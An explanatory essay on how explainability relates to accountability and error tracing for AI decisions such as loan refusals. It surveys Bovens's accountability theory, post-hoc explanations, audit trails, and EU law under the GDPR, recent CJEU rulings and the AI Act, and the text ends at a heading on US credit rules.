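# Explainability and Accountability in AI: Why Explanations Are Required and Why They Do Not Trace Errors

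## Accountability, explanation and error tracing defined

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people or to advise the staff who make them. An explanation is a human-readable account of how an AI system got from particular inputs to a particular output, and a system is explainable if someone can give such an account. Laws, ethics guidelines and many researchers treat explainability as a condition of accountability, on the ground that people must understand a decision before they can contest it or hold anyone responsible for it. Writers on the subject still usually list the two separately. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) lists six requirements of trustworthy AI, including transparency and explainability (how well people can understand a system and its decisions) and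 accountability (who is responsible for those decisions).

Error tracing means finding the fault that produced a particular wrong output and where that fault entered. The fault may be in the model, but it may equally be in a data supplier's record, the code around the model or a threshold that a manager set. The question connecting accountability, explanation and error tracing is whether being able to explain a decision lets anyone find and correct what went wrong.

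### Accountability as a relationship

The standard definition of accountability comes from the study of government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted to establish whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone, but found the word "accountability" too vague for that purpose. He therefore defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

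When a bank refuses a loan because a model gave the applicant a low score, the actor is the bank, since Bovens allows an organisation as well as an individual to fill that role. The model cannot be the actor. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) repeats a comparison with a shooting, in which the bullet plays a causal part, but nobody thinks it acted with intent, and blaming it distracts from the person who fired. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) is looser about this, at times describing the AI itself as the agent that a forum questions and sanctions, although in its working description the forum questions "a responsible party".

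The possible forums are the applicant, a financial regulator, a court and an ombudsman. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because different forums demand different information and apply different standards. A court wants to know whether the refusal was lawful. A regulator may care more about whether the bank tested the model before using it, and the applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down. One document is unlikely to satisfy all three. The applicant is also a weak forum, because she can question the bank but cannot penalise it. Bovens accepts that the consequences may come from someone else. Ombudsmen, for example, often cannot enforce their recommendations and rely on parliament to apply pressure. But the applicant still needs a way to complain to a body with power, because otherwise a letter explaining the refusal gives her only information.

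The bank must account for its conduct, which includes much more than the score. It bought or built the model, tested it or failed to, chose the score below which it refuses loans, and decided whether a loan officer may overrule the result. An explanation of the score describes how the model got from a loan application to a number. Bovens's definition requires both an explanation and a justification, in which the bank says why it considers it right to lend by that number.

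The forum must then be able to challenge what it hears. Kun observes that work on AI accountability focuses on the request for information and the response, and often leaves out the debate that should follow. In the loan case, this debate would let the applicant reply that the bank has misjudged her circumstances.

Consequences may be formal, such as a fine or an order to pay compensation, or informal, such as bad publicity. A forum with a veto can also block or change the decision. Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition, and some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never uses, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Kun agrees and adds a further step, updating the AI system, because he thinks the purpose of accountability is to protect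 people from future harm. A bank can hardly update its system if it does not know what to change.

### Written rules and learned models

A bank could program its lending software to refuse anyone who has missed three payments in the past year. A programmer could then read the code and point to the line that produced a refusal.

A learned model is built differently. Developers collect records of past loans, including each borrower's income and debts and whether the loan was repaid. They then run a training procedure that adjusts a set of numbers, the model's parameters, to make the scores fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The code that computes a score is mostly generic arithmetic. If the developers trained the model on other borrowers, it could score the same applicant quite differently without any change to this code, because the parameters come from the data.

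Reading the code therefore shows how the computer calculates, but not why this applicant scored low. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) describe the parameters of neural networks, which are models made of many connected layers of such arithmetic, as virtually incomprehensible to humans. They think disclosing source code may do little to help anyone understand a system, except in a serious lawsuit or accident investigation, where they would expect the parties to see the code together with the training and test data. They add that hand-written rules can also become too complex for users to follow, as happened with the "expert systems" that researchers were already studying in the 1970s.

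*How the machine thinks* distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as those used for loan qualification and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical skill, and the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Publishing the model would deal with secrecy, and a loan applicant without technical skill could hire an expert, but the expert would still have to make sense of the model's parameters.

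Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people chose its purpose, made assumptions in building it and judged it fit for use. They can explain all of that even if nobody can follow the arithmetic. In his example, a credit model learns to use the quality of a borrower's clothing, which may well correlate with income but doesn't make anyone creditworthy. A proper review should reject that model before it scores anyone. Kroll wants policy to require organisations to record and disclose their assumptions, their choices and their reasons for thinking a system adequate, instead of explaining each thing it does. This is a strong reply to a bank that pleads ignorance of its own model, but it offers less to an individual applicant, because a model that passed a careful review can still get her case wrong.

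### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation concerns the behaviour of the whole model. Suppose the bank uses a scorecard that awards points for income, time in the current job and repayment history, and lends to anyone with at least 500 points. The scorecard is the global explanation. The local explanation is that the applicant has 470 points, having lost 40 for two missed payments.

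This model is readable by design, so nobody needs special software to explain it. The strictest form of readability is simulatability, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines as a person's ability to inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output for a given input. A weaker form is decomposability, which the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines as the ability to explain each part of the model, including every input, even when the whole is too much to hold in mind.

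A model's type does not determine whether people can understand it. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) warns against assuming that a decision tree, which sorts cases through a branching series of questions, is always simple enough to follow, or that a neural network never is. Size also matters, since most applicants would be unable to follow a scorecard with four hundred lines. For the same reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the levels of questions in its standard decision trees.

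When people cannot read a model, a separate method can compute a post-hoc explanation, after the model has produced its output. The method might alter the inputs slightly, run the model again and record how the score changes. The explanation often takes one of two forms. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, such as 40 points lost to missed payments. A counterfactual explanation describes which change to the input would have changed the output. For example, without the missed payments, the applicant would have scored 510 points and received the loan.

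*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes this distinction between understanding how a model works and extracting further information from it, though it notes that the distinction is not absolute. On the scorecard, the applicant's sum is the calculation that decided her case. A post-hoc explanation is a separate calculation about the model's calculation, so somebody has to check that it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model computed.

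Beaudouin and colleagues use "post hoc" as another name for "local", but the two terms describe different properties. The applicant's sum on the scorecard is a local explanation that needs no post-hoc method, and some post-hoc methods try to summarise an entire model.

### Transparency and traceability

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, whether or not anyone understands or uses it. A bank that posted a million parameters on its website would be transparent without explaining anything. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability but not as accountability itself, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

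Definitions of explainability and transparency vary. Beaudouin and colleagues place explainability inside transparency, and cite other scholars who do the reverse. They note that the European Commission counts both explainability and traceability as parts of transparency. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* uses "transparency" to mean an understanding of the model's mechanism.

Traceability is the property of a system whose records make error tracing possible. Engineers had the idea long before the current interest in AI. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system components and tests, especially where one item precedes another. A security control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology requires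 that a security-relevant action be traceable to the person or organisation on whose behalf the system takes it. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets a broader requirement, that one can establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses an imagined case to show what such records add. A bank runs a chat assistant on a large language model, which generates text. The assistant recommends a mortgage to a customer, and the bank's underwriters later judge it unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running that day, which prompt templates (the standing instructions that engineers add to a customer's question) were active, who approved the release, and whether anyone applied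 an emergency fix. An explanation of how the model turned its input into a recommendation would not show who approved the release or whether the bank had meant to run that version. Ojewale and colleagues report that organisations often cannot reconstruct these facts after an error, because the records are scattered across engineering tools and email threads or never existed.

These records serve accountability directly. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as well as judging and punishing conduct. A forum that punishes someone without establishing the facts has no good way of knowing whether it punished the right person.

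### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is harder to place when many people build a system. Bovens, following earlier work by Dennis Thompson, describes how so many officials handle a policy that outsiders cannot work out who contributed what. Officials leave their posts before their ideas take effect, and an organisation ends up acting on "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, describe the four levels at which she found it. No one person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups of engineers write separate parts, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes the problem worse. One group frames the task and picks the data,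 others train and select the model, and others monitor it in use. Many developers also start from a model that many people at another company have already built and trained.

In the loan case, a credit agency may have supplied the repayment history and a vendor may have supplied the model, while the bank's engineers connected the two and a committee chose the cut-off. Inspecting the model would cover only the vendor's part. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) credits Singh, Cobbe and Norval with the view that accountability also requires exposing how data flows across technical and organisational boundaries.

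Bovens suggests that forums can avoid part of the difficulty by treating the organisation as the actor. A court can then hold the bank to account for the refusal without first working out what its engineers and its committee each did. The bank still has to find out whether to correct the agency's record, the vendor's model, its own connecting code or the cut-off. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through reused models as a technical challenge that people can meet.

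## The argument that accountability requires explanation

Under Bovens's definition, the bank must already explain its own conduct. People who call for explainable AI also argue that the bank cannot account for refusing a loan unless somebody can explain how the model scored the applicant.

The argument has five steps. The bank discloses information about the decision, and the applicant understands it. She or someone helping her then notices an error. She contests the decision or gets the bank to correct it, and a forum decides who was responsible.

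### What each step assumes

Disclosure is possible only if the information exists. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that a doctor can usually give her reasons for a diagnosis afterwards, whereas an AI system keeps no record of a decision unless its designers build it to. The bank also chooses what to release. Johnson (2022) notes in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* that transparency always involves such choices, so the bank may not publish the information people need to hold it to account.

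Understanding depends on the form of the information. In *Beyond Transparency*, a manuscript about algorithms in government, Pamuk argues that technical disclosure gives the public too much detail about parameters and calculations and too little help in interpreting it.

To detect an error, the applicant needs a standard to judge by. If she reads that she lost 40 points for two missed payments, and she never missed one, she will see the mistake. If she lost the points for her postcode, she needs some idea of whether a postcode ought to count. The explanation must also be faithful, and the error must be recognizable as an error. Kroll observes that a computer system's wrong answers also come with explanations, that these may sound plausible, and that people tend to believe answers from a machine. A poor explanation could therefore make an error harder to spot.

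Contesting the decision requires someone at the bank with the authority to reverse it, and correcting the model requires someone who knows how. Assigning responsibility assumes that the error can be traced to a person or organisation that had a duty to prevent it, which is often hard to establish when many people built the system.

The steps can happen in a different order. A rejected applicant whose neighbour got the same loan on the same income and debts has a reason to complain before the bank explains anything.

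### When people owe an explanation

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and their co-authors were a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, convened by the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard. They began with the explanations that society and American law already demand of human decision-makers. An explanation, in their view, should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output, which means answering at least one of three questions:

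- What were the main factors in the decision? A court deciding who gets custody of a child should consider the child's interests, and a prosecutor should not consider race. A list of factors lets others check.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This matters when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses, such as race in college admissions.
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one? A bank may treat income as decisive, but it should not give income more weight for one applicant than for another in much the same position.

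An investigator can answer each of these questions without following the model's arithmetic. For example, they could run the loan application again with only the applicant's race changed. If the result changes, race played a part, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues think the law would need no further explanation. They leave the company to decide whether to look for the cause, which could be bad training data or a bad algorithm. On their account, an explanation can be enough for a court without identifying the fault that produced the decision.

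Explanations take time and effort. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore set three conditions for demanding an explanation. First, the decision must affect someone other than the person who made it. An investor may owe an explanation for losing a client's money, but not for losing his own. Second, knowing about an error must be useful, for example for compensating the victim or improving later decisions. Third, there must be some reason to suspect an error.

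The suspicion can come from the inputs, as when a lender never looked at the applicant's credit report, or from the output, as when a self-driving car veers off an empty road. It can also come from the decision-maker's incentives, which is why society may want company directors to explain decisions that look perfectly proper. All three conditions are matters of degree. Strong suspicion can justify asking for an explanation even when the harm is fairly minor, and a serious injury can justify asking on weaker evidence.

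The applicant is supposed to use the explanation to find the error, but she needs some sign of an error before anyone owes her the explanation. She sees only her own refusal, and a low credit score is rarely as obvious a sign of error as a car leaving the road. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe one way around this in American discrimination law, where the sign can come from many people's results. In areas such as employment and housing, statistics showing that a decision-maker disproportionately excludes one race can be enough to make it explain itself.

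### Statistics and proofs as alternatives

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with two other tools of accountability, one of which is statistical evidence about a system's overall performance. People might justify using an automatic landing system for aircraft by showing that it has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, without explaining any particular landing. Statistics can also reveal that a lender approves more loans for men than for women when other factors are equal, and some discrimination can be detected only this way.

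The other tool is a theoretical guarantee, or a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified. People trust encryption on this basis. But a proof needs an exact statement of the problem and the solution, and for most decisions nobody can supply one. A bank cannot prove that its model identifies creditworthy people without a formal definition of creditworthiness. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think explanation is best suited to such problems, where people have not fully specified the objective and the inputs may be wrong.

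They also point out that overall performance figures cannot settle blame for a single decision. Suppose the bank could show that 97 of every 100 applicants it refused would have defaulted. Neither the applicant nor an ombudsman could tell from that figure whether she was one of the other three. This is a good reason to want more than statistics, but an explanation may not settle the matter either. She could learn exactly which factors lowered her score and still not know whether she would have repaid.

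Doshi-Velez and colleagues do not want explanations everywhere, either. If a system makes fewer errors overall when it doesn't offer explanations, they would consider using that version and monitoring whether its errors fall on protected groups. They recommend holding AI systems, for now, to roughly the standard that applies to people, so that nobody can avoid explaining a decision by handing it to a machine.

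### The moral case

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral claim to explanations. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports that Vredenburgh bases this claim on a right to informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests. This includes planning before a decision and remedying mistakes and unfairness after it. For example, a person who knows how a lender decides might pay off a debt before she applies.

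Buijsman groups this argument with others about autonomy and democratic legitimacy. All of them rest on the view that good results are not enough. Even if a bank made the decisions its customers would have wanted, the customers would lack something important if they could not influence those decisions.

Pamuk doubts that explanations always give people this control. She imagines a child-protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents what they must change to keep their child. The advice might be to arrive on time for appointments, get mental health treatment or move house. Parents can then affect the outcome, but they have to take the advice on trust because it gives them no way to judge whether the system is reliable or its demands are reasonable. The state also gains power over how they live. The objection is strongest against counterfactual explanations. They give no reasons that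 a person can dispute, and remedying a past mistake requires such reasons.

### Explaining and being held responsible

Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, separate the duty to explain from the consequences that may follow. They think an explanation of how an AI system led to a bad outcome is often necessary, but not sufficient, for deciding whom to hold responsible.

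Usually, more people have to explain what happened than have to face consequences for it. After an accident, an employee may have to give evidence in court even though the employer owed the legal duty to the victim. A court can also impose consequences without examining the defendant's reasons, as it does under strict liability, where a defendant is liable without being at fault. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of American product law, under which a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer chose the design. A legislature could similarly make banks compensate every applicant they wrongly refuse, whatever the model did, though the applicant would still have to show that the refusal was wrong.

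Porter and colleagues distinguish three kinds of account, using the example of a system that recommends treatments. A description is that the system recommended insulin. A causal explanation is that insulin lowered the patient's glucose. A normative explanation gives reasons why insulin was the right choice, for instance that simpler treatments had failed and insulin was likely to save the patient's life.

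Technical explanation methods help describe a model's output by identifying the inputs that counted most, and they can approximate its causes. They cannot supply the normative explanation, which has to come from the people who built or used the system. Porter and colleagues worry that these people will use the technical data to avoid giving one. A bank that answers a complaint with a chart of feature weights has described the score without defending its decision to lend on that basis.

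### Scrutiny of the design

Kroll wants organisations to disclose their design choices and their reasons for trusting a system, but he rejects an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity, because some faults exist only across many decisions. He cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess arrestees. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk for rearrest nearly twice as often as white arrestees. No arrestee could have discovered this from an explanation of his own score.

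Kroll would ask who set the system's requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know the system does what they intended. Engineers in safety-critical fields already answer questions like these in assurance cases, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended.

Pamuk gives an example in which such reasons had consequences. When Covid-19 forced England to cancel A-levels, its main school-leaving exams, the government used an algorithm to predict grades from each school's past results, pupils' rankings within the school and their earlier exam results. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the largest reductions. Explaining to one pupil which ranking would have earned her a better grade would have been useless to her, because she could no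 longer change her ranking, and the explanation would not have revealed this pattern.

Officials explained that they had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. According to Pamuk, these explanations let the public connect particular choices to the results. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. The case supports Kroll's view of what to explain. It is weaker evidence that explanations uncover errors, because students could already see that their grades were lower than they had expected.

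Buijsman replies to such proposals that information about a system's aims, biases and performance helps people oppose the system as a whole, but not challenge a single decision. A mistake in one case may be serious without making the whole system unacceptable. Kroll accepts that reviewing the design and explaining individual outputs can support each other, so he disagrees with defenders of explanation mostly about which to demand first.

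### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers would drop the demand for explanations if a system is reliable enough. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) surveys their arguments and replies to each. Alex John London, for example, argues that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still do not fully understand lithium. Evidence that these drugs helped patients justified their use, but theories about why a treatment ought to work have sometimes led doctors to harm people. London concludes that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can leave diseases undiagnosed.

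Buijsman replies that aspirin is a treatment, whereas a diagnostic model helps to make a decision. A doctor who cannot explain how aspirin works can still say that she prescribed it because it has helped patients with similar symptoms and trials support its use, and other doctors can judge those reasons. Not knowing how a drug works is therefore different from having no reasons for a decision. But a doctor might also give the model's record of accuracy as her reason for following it, and London would probably accept that.

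Scott Robbins argues that the demand for an explanation should apply to the decision instead of the algorithm. Few people mind that nobody can fully explain the moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because the moves harm no one. For decisions that can do harm, he sees a catch-22. A person can use an explanation only if she knows which considerations are acceptable. But if she knows that, Robbins argues, a programmer could write those considerations into ordinary rules without machine learning.

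Buijsman thinks this is plainly false, because people can often judge a decision that they could not reduce to rules. Most people can recognise a cat or a good driver without being able to define either completely. Similarly, a loan officer may know that income is a proper consideration and clothing is not, without knowing how many points income should carry.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma add that a method for explaining an opaque model also needs justifying. If a second system produces the explanation, someone has to show that it describes the first system correctly, and Durán and Jongsma fear that this leads to an infinite regress. Buijsman answers that some methods correctly describe part of a model's behaviour. A counterfactual explanation, for example, identifies a change to the input that would alter the output. He concedes that these methods do not make the model transparent.

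London's argument is strongest on whether to use a system at all. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic models has good reason to pick the more accurate one. But a patient the model misdiagnoses is in the same position as the refused applicant, because the model's overall accuracy cannot show what went wrong in her case.

### Seeing a system without power over it

A person might also understand a system perfectly and still be unable to do anything about it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made this point in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which Pamuk cites for the view that transparency can be ineffective if citizens cannot sanction officials.

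Johnson describes focusing on algorithms alone as "a false path" to accountability. Building on Bovens, she treats accountability as a social practice that limits power and depends on shared norms about who owes an explanation for what. She compares this with a bridge that collapses because a beam failed. Investigators ask whether the manufacturer made the beam badly, the designer specified the wrong size, the contractor installed it wrongly or someone allowed too much weight on the bridge. They can answer each question because each job has its own standards. Johnson thinks the people who design and use algorithms have few comparable standards. A bank's engineers could therefore explain exactly how they selected their training data, but a forum might still be unable to judge whether they had done it badly.

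Pamuk adds that disclosure can shift power to the experts who interpret it. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was unusually open about an algorithm that helps its staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It published data, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher observe the work. Academics then disagreed about whether the tool was biased against black families or poor ones. In Pamuk's view, the county never presented its own aims and trade-offs to the families most affected.

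These objections are to treating explanation as sufficient, and Johnson accepts that making algorithms transparent can help people hold designers and users to account. She also gives a reason to demand explanations before anyone can enforce the demand. When activists press a company to explain its environmental record and it publishes a report, even an evasive report strengthens the expectation that the company owes the public an answer, and that expectation may later become law.

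### Explanations as a working tool

In his 2026 article, Buijsman, of Delft University of Technology, tries to answer the defenders of reliability by their own standard, which is outcomes. He argues that a model's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment he cites, participants trying to identify deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer. People can also trust a system too much. In another study, recruiters with a more accurate assistant put in less effort and made worse choices than recruiters with a less accurate one.

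Buijsman concludes that staff need explanations to know when to follow a system and when to overrule it. His evidence that staff struggle with this decision is better than his evidence that explanations help. He concedes that common explanation methods have produced little or no improvement in experiments, although a few studies found some benefit from explanations designed for a particular task. He thinks the common methods don't give people any real understanding, so the experiments are weak evidence about what understanding would achieve. He may be right, but this makes his claim hard to test, because he can attribute any disappointing result to a bad explanation.

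His second claim is that explanations help developers correct a system after a mistake. He is cautious here too, and concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking. Even when developers know why a model failed, they can do little except retrain it on different data, and directly changing its internal parameters can have unintended effects.

He proposes making the decision explainable even if the model is not. He describes a health insurer whose system pays straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without the system's help. If the employee rejects a claim, she can give her own reasons. A bank could do the same by letting a model approve loans and leaving every possible refusal to a loan officer.

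This would give a refused applicant reasons to dispute and someone to dispute them with. It works less well for mistaken approvals. Buijsman says that an approved claim does not need contesting, which is reasonable for insurance, but a borrower who turned out to be unable to afford a loan that a model approved might well want to contest the approval.

### Which steps rest on values

Whether the bank owes the applicant any information, and whether she should be able to contest its decision, are questions about values. Vredenburgh's argument is also about values, and no experiment could refute the claim that people should be able to speak for themselves. Assigning responsibility depends on values too, since a society has to decide whether to punish only those at fault or to impose strict liability. But the forum still needs facts about who did what and how those actions contributed to the harm.

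Researchers can test whether people understand the explanations they receive, whether they then find more errors, and whether the bank can use what it learns to correct its model. Someone also has to decide what counts as an error, which is a normative question. People can reasonably disagree about whether a lender should use postcodes, but researchers can measure whether an explanation helps an applicant notice that the bank used hers.

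The moral case depends partly on these measurements. If the right to explanation is meant to help people advocate for themselves, the bank does not satisfy it by sending a letter the applicant cannot understand or use.

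## What the law requires to be explained and recorded

A bank that refuses a loan may have to give the applicant reasons, and it may also have to keep records or disclose them to a regulator or court. The reasons help the applicant understand and contest the decision, while the records, which the applicant rarely sees, help the regulator or court establish what happened and who was responsible. Most duties to give reasons already apply, but the European Union (EU) has postponed its main record-keeping rules for AI until December 2027 at the earliest.

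### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 permits such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

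The word "explanation" appears in neither article, only in recital 71, a passage in the preamble that lists an explanation of the decision among the suitable safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create rights. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that the GDPR gives nobody a right to have a particular decision explained. On their reading, Article 15(1)(h) requires only a general description of how a system works, which a bank could write before deciding anything about the applicant. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her other rights, including the right to contest a decision. The applicant could not learn from a general description of a credit model which of its inputs to dispute.

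### Who must explain a credit score

A right to an explanation is of little use if the organisation that owes the explanation does not have the information to give it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether a person will repay a loan by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved.

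In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but claimed trade secrecy over the factors and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint.

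SCHUFA's argument would have left nobody to explain the refusal. The agency would have had no duty to explain it because, on this argument, it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores. The CJEU avoided this by ruling that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The ruling deals with one part of the problem of many hands by placing the duty to explain on the company that holds the information.

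It also means that Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if no one complains. *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the German court still had to examine whether Germany's law on scoring provides a valid exception. Any such law must require measures to minimise the risk of errors and to correct inaccurate data.

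The ruling depends on how lenders behave. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the least clear condition of Article 22 was whether a score counts as a decision, and the CJEU relied on the German court's description of lending practice. If a bank could show that its loan officers often depart from the score, the agency might fall outside the ruling. The applicant would struggle to dispute this because the bank holds the evidence.

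### What the explanation must contain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, but the company gave her nothing further. The City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, and CK went back to court.

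The information she had received also seemed to be untrue, because it showed that her credit standing was very good, although the company's actual profile of her had led the operator to turn her down. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

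In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled the main point in the dispute over the GDPR by ruling that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result in their own case. The court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that a person cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

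The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It distinguished the explanation from the data, which CK could check for errors under the general right of access in Article 15(1). That right also covered the profile the operator had received, and the company then had to explain why that profile differed from the favourable one it had shown her.

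A company that invokes trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because a country cannot decide the outcome of this weighing in advance.

The words "actually applied" legally require a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes the calculation the company used. But the ruling does not entitle CK to everything her expert thought she needed to verify the explanation. She suspected a discrepancy because the company had praised her credit and the operator had refused her. If the company had sent her a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal, she would have had little reason to question it. An authority or court that obtained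 the underlying calculation could discover that the explanation was false, but only if someone asked it to check.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. Its draft would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Banks could then automate refusals more easily, though applicants could still contest them. The draft would also let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data, which could affect an applicant who mainly wants evidence for a lawsuit. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI law but left the GDPR unchanged.

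### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's 2024 AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the main sensitive uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness.

*Article 86* applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of one of these systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can require the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would cover a loan refusal by an officer who had considered the model's output. The explanation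 must cover the decision as a whole, so it would include any reasons the officer added.

People probably cannot use this right yet. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which set out which systems are high-risk and what duties follow. These sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponed provisions include Article 13, which requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Papers that give August 2026 as the start of the Article 13 duties are out of date.

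Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, confirms that the general date is unchanged and applies unless the law sets a specific one. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, from the law firm Steptoe, reports that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

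But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the provision that makes the uses in Annex III high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111(2) also suggests that the right has no practical effect before that date. It exempts operators, which include deployers, from the Act for high-risk systems already on the market before then, unless the systems' design later changes significantly. A court could still decide that a use's listing in Annex III is enough for Article 86 to apply. But the text better supports the view that the right has no practical effect until December 2027, and an applicant would be unwise to rely on the right before then.

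The exemption could also last well beyond that date. The European Parliament and Council explain that once a provider has lawfully marketed one unit of a system, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. In 2029, a bank could therefore buy a credit model that a vendor first sold in November 2027 and still owe no explanation under the AI Act. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

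### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

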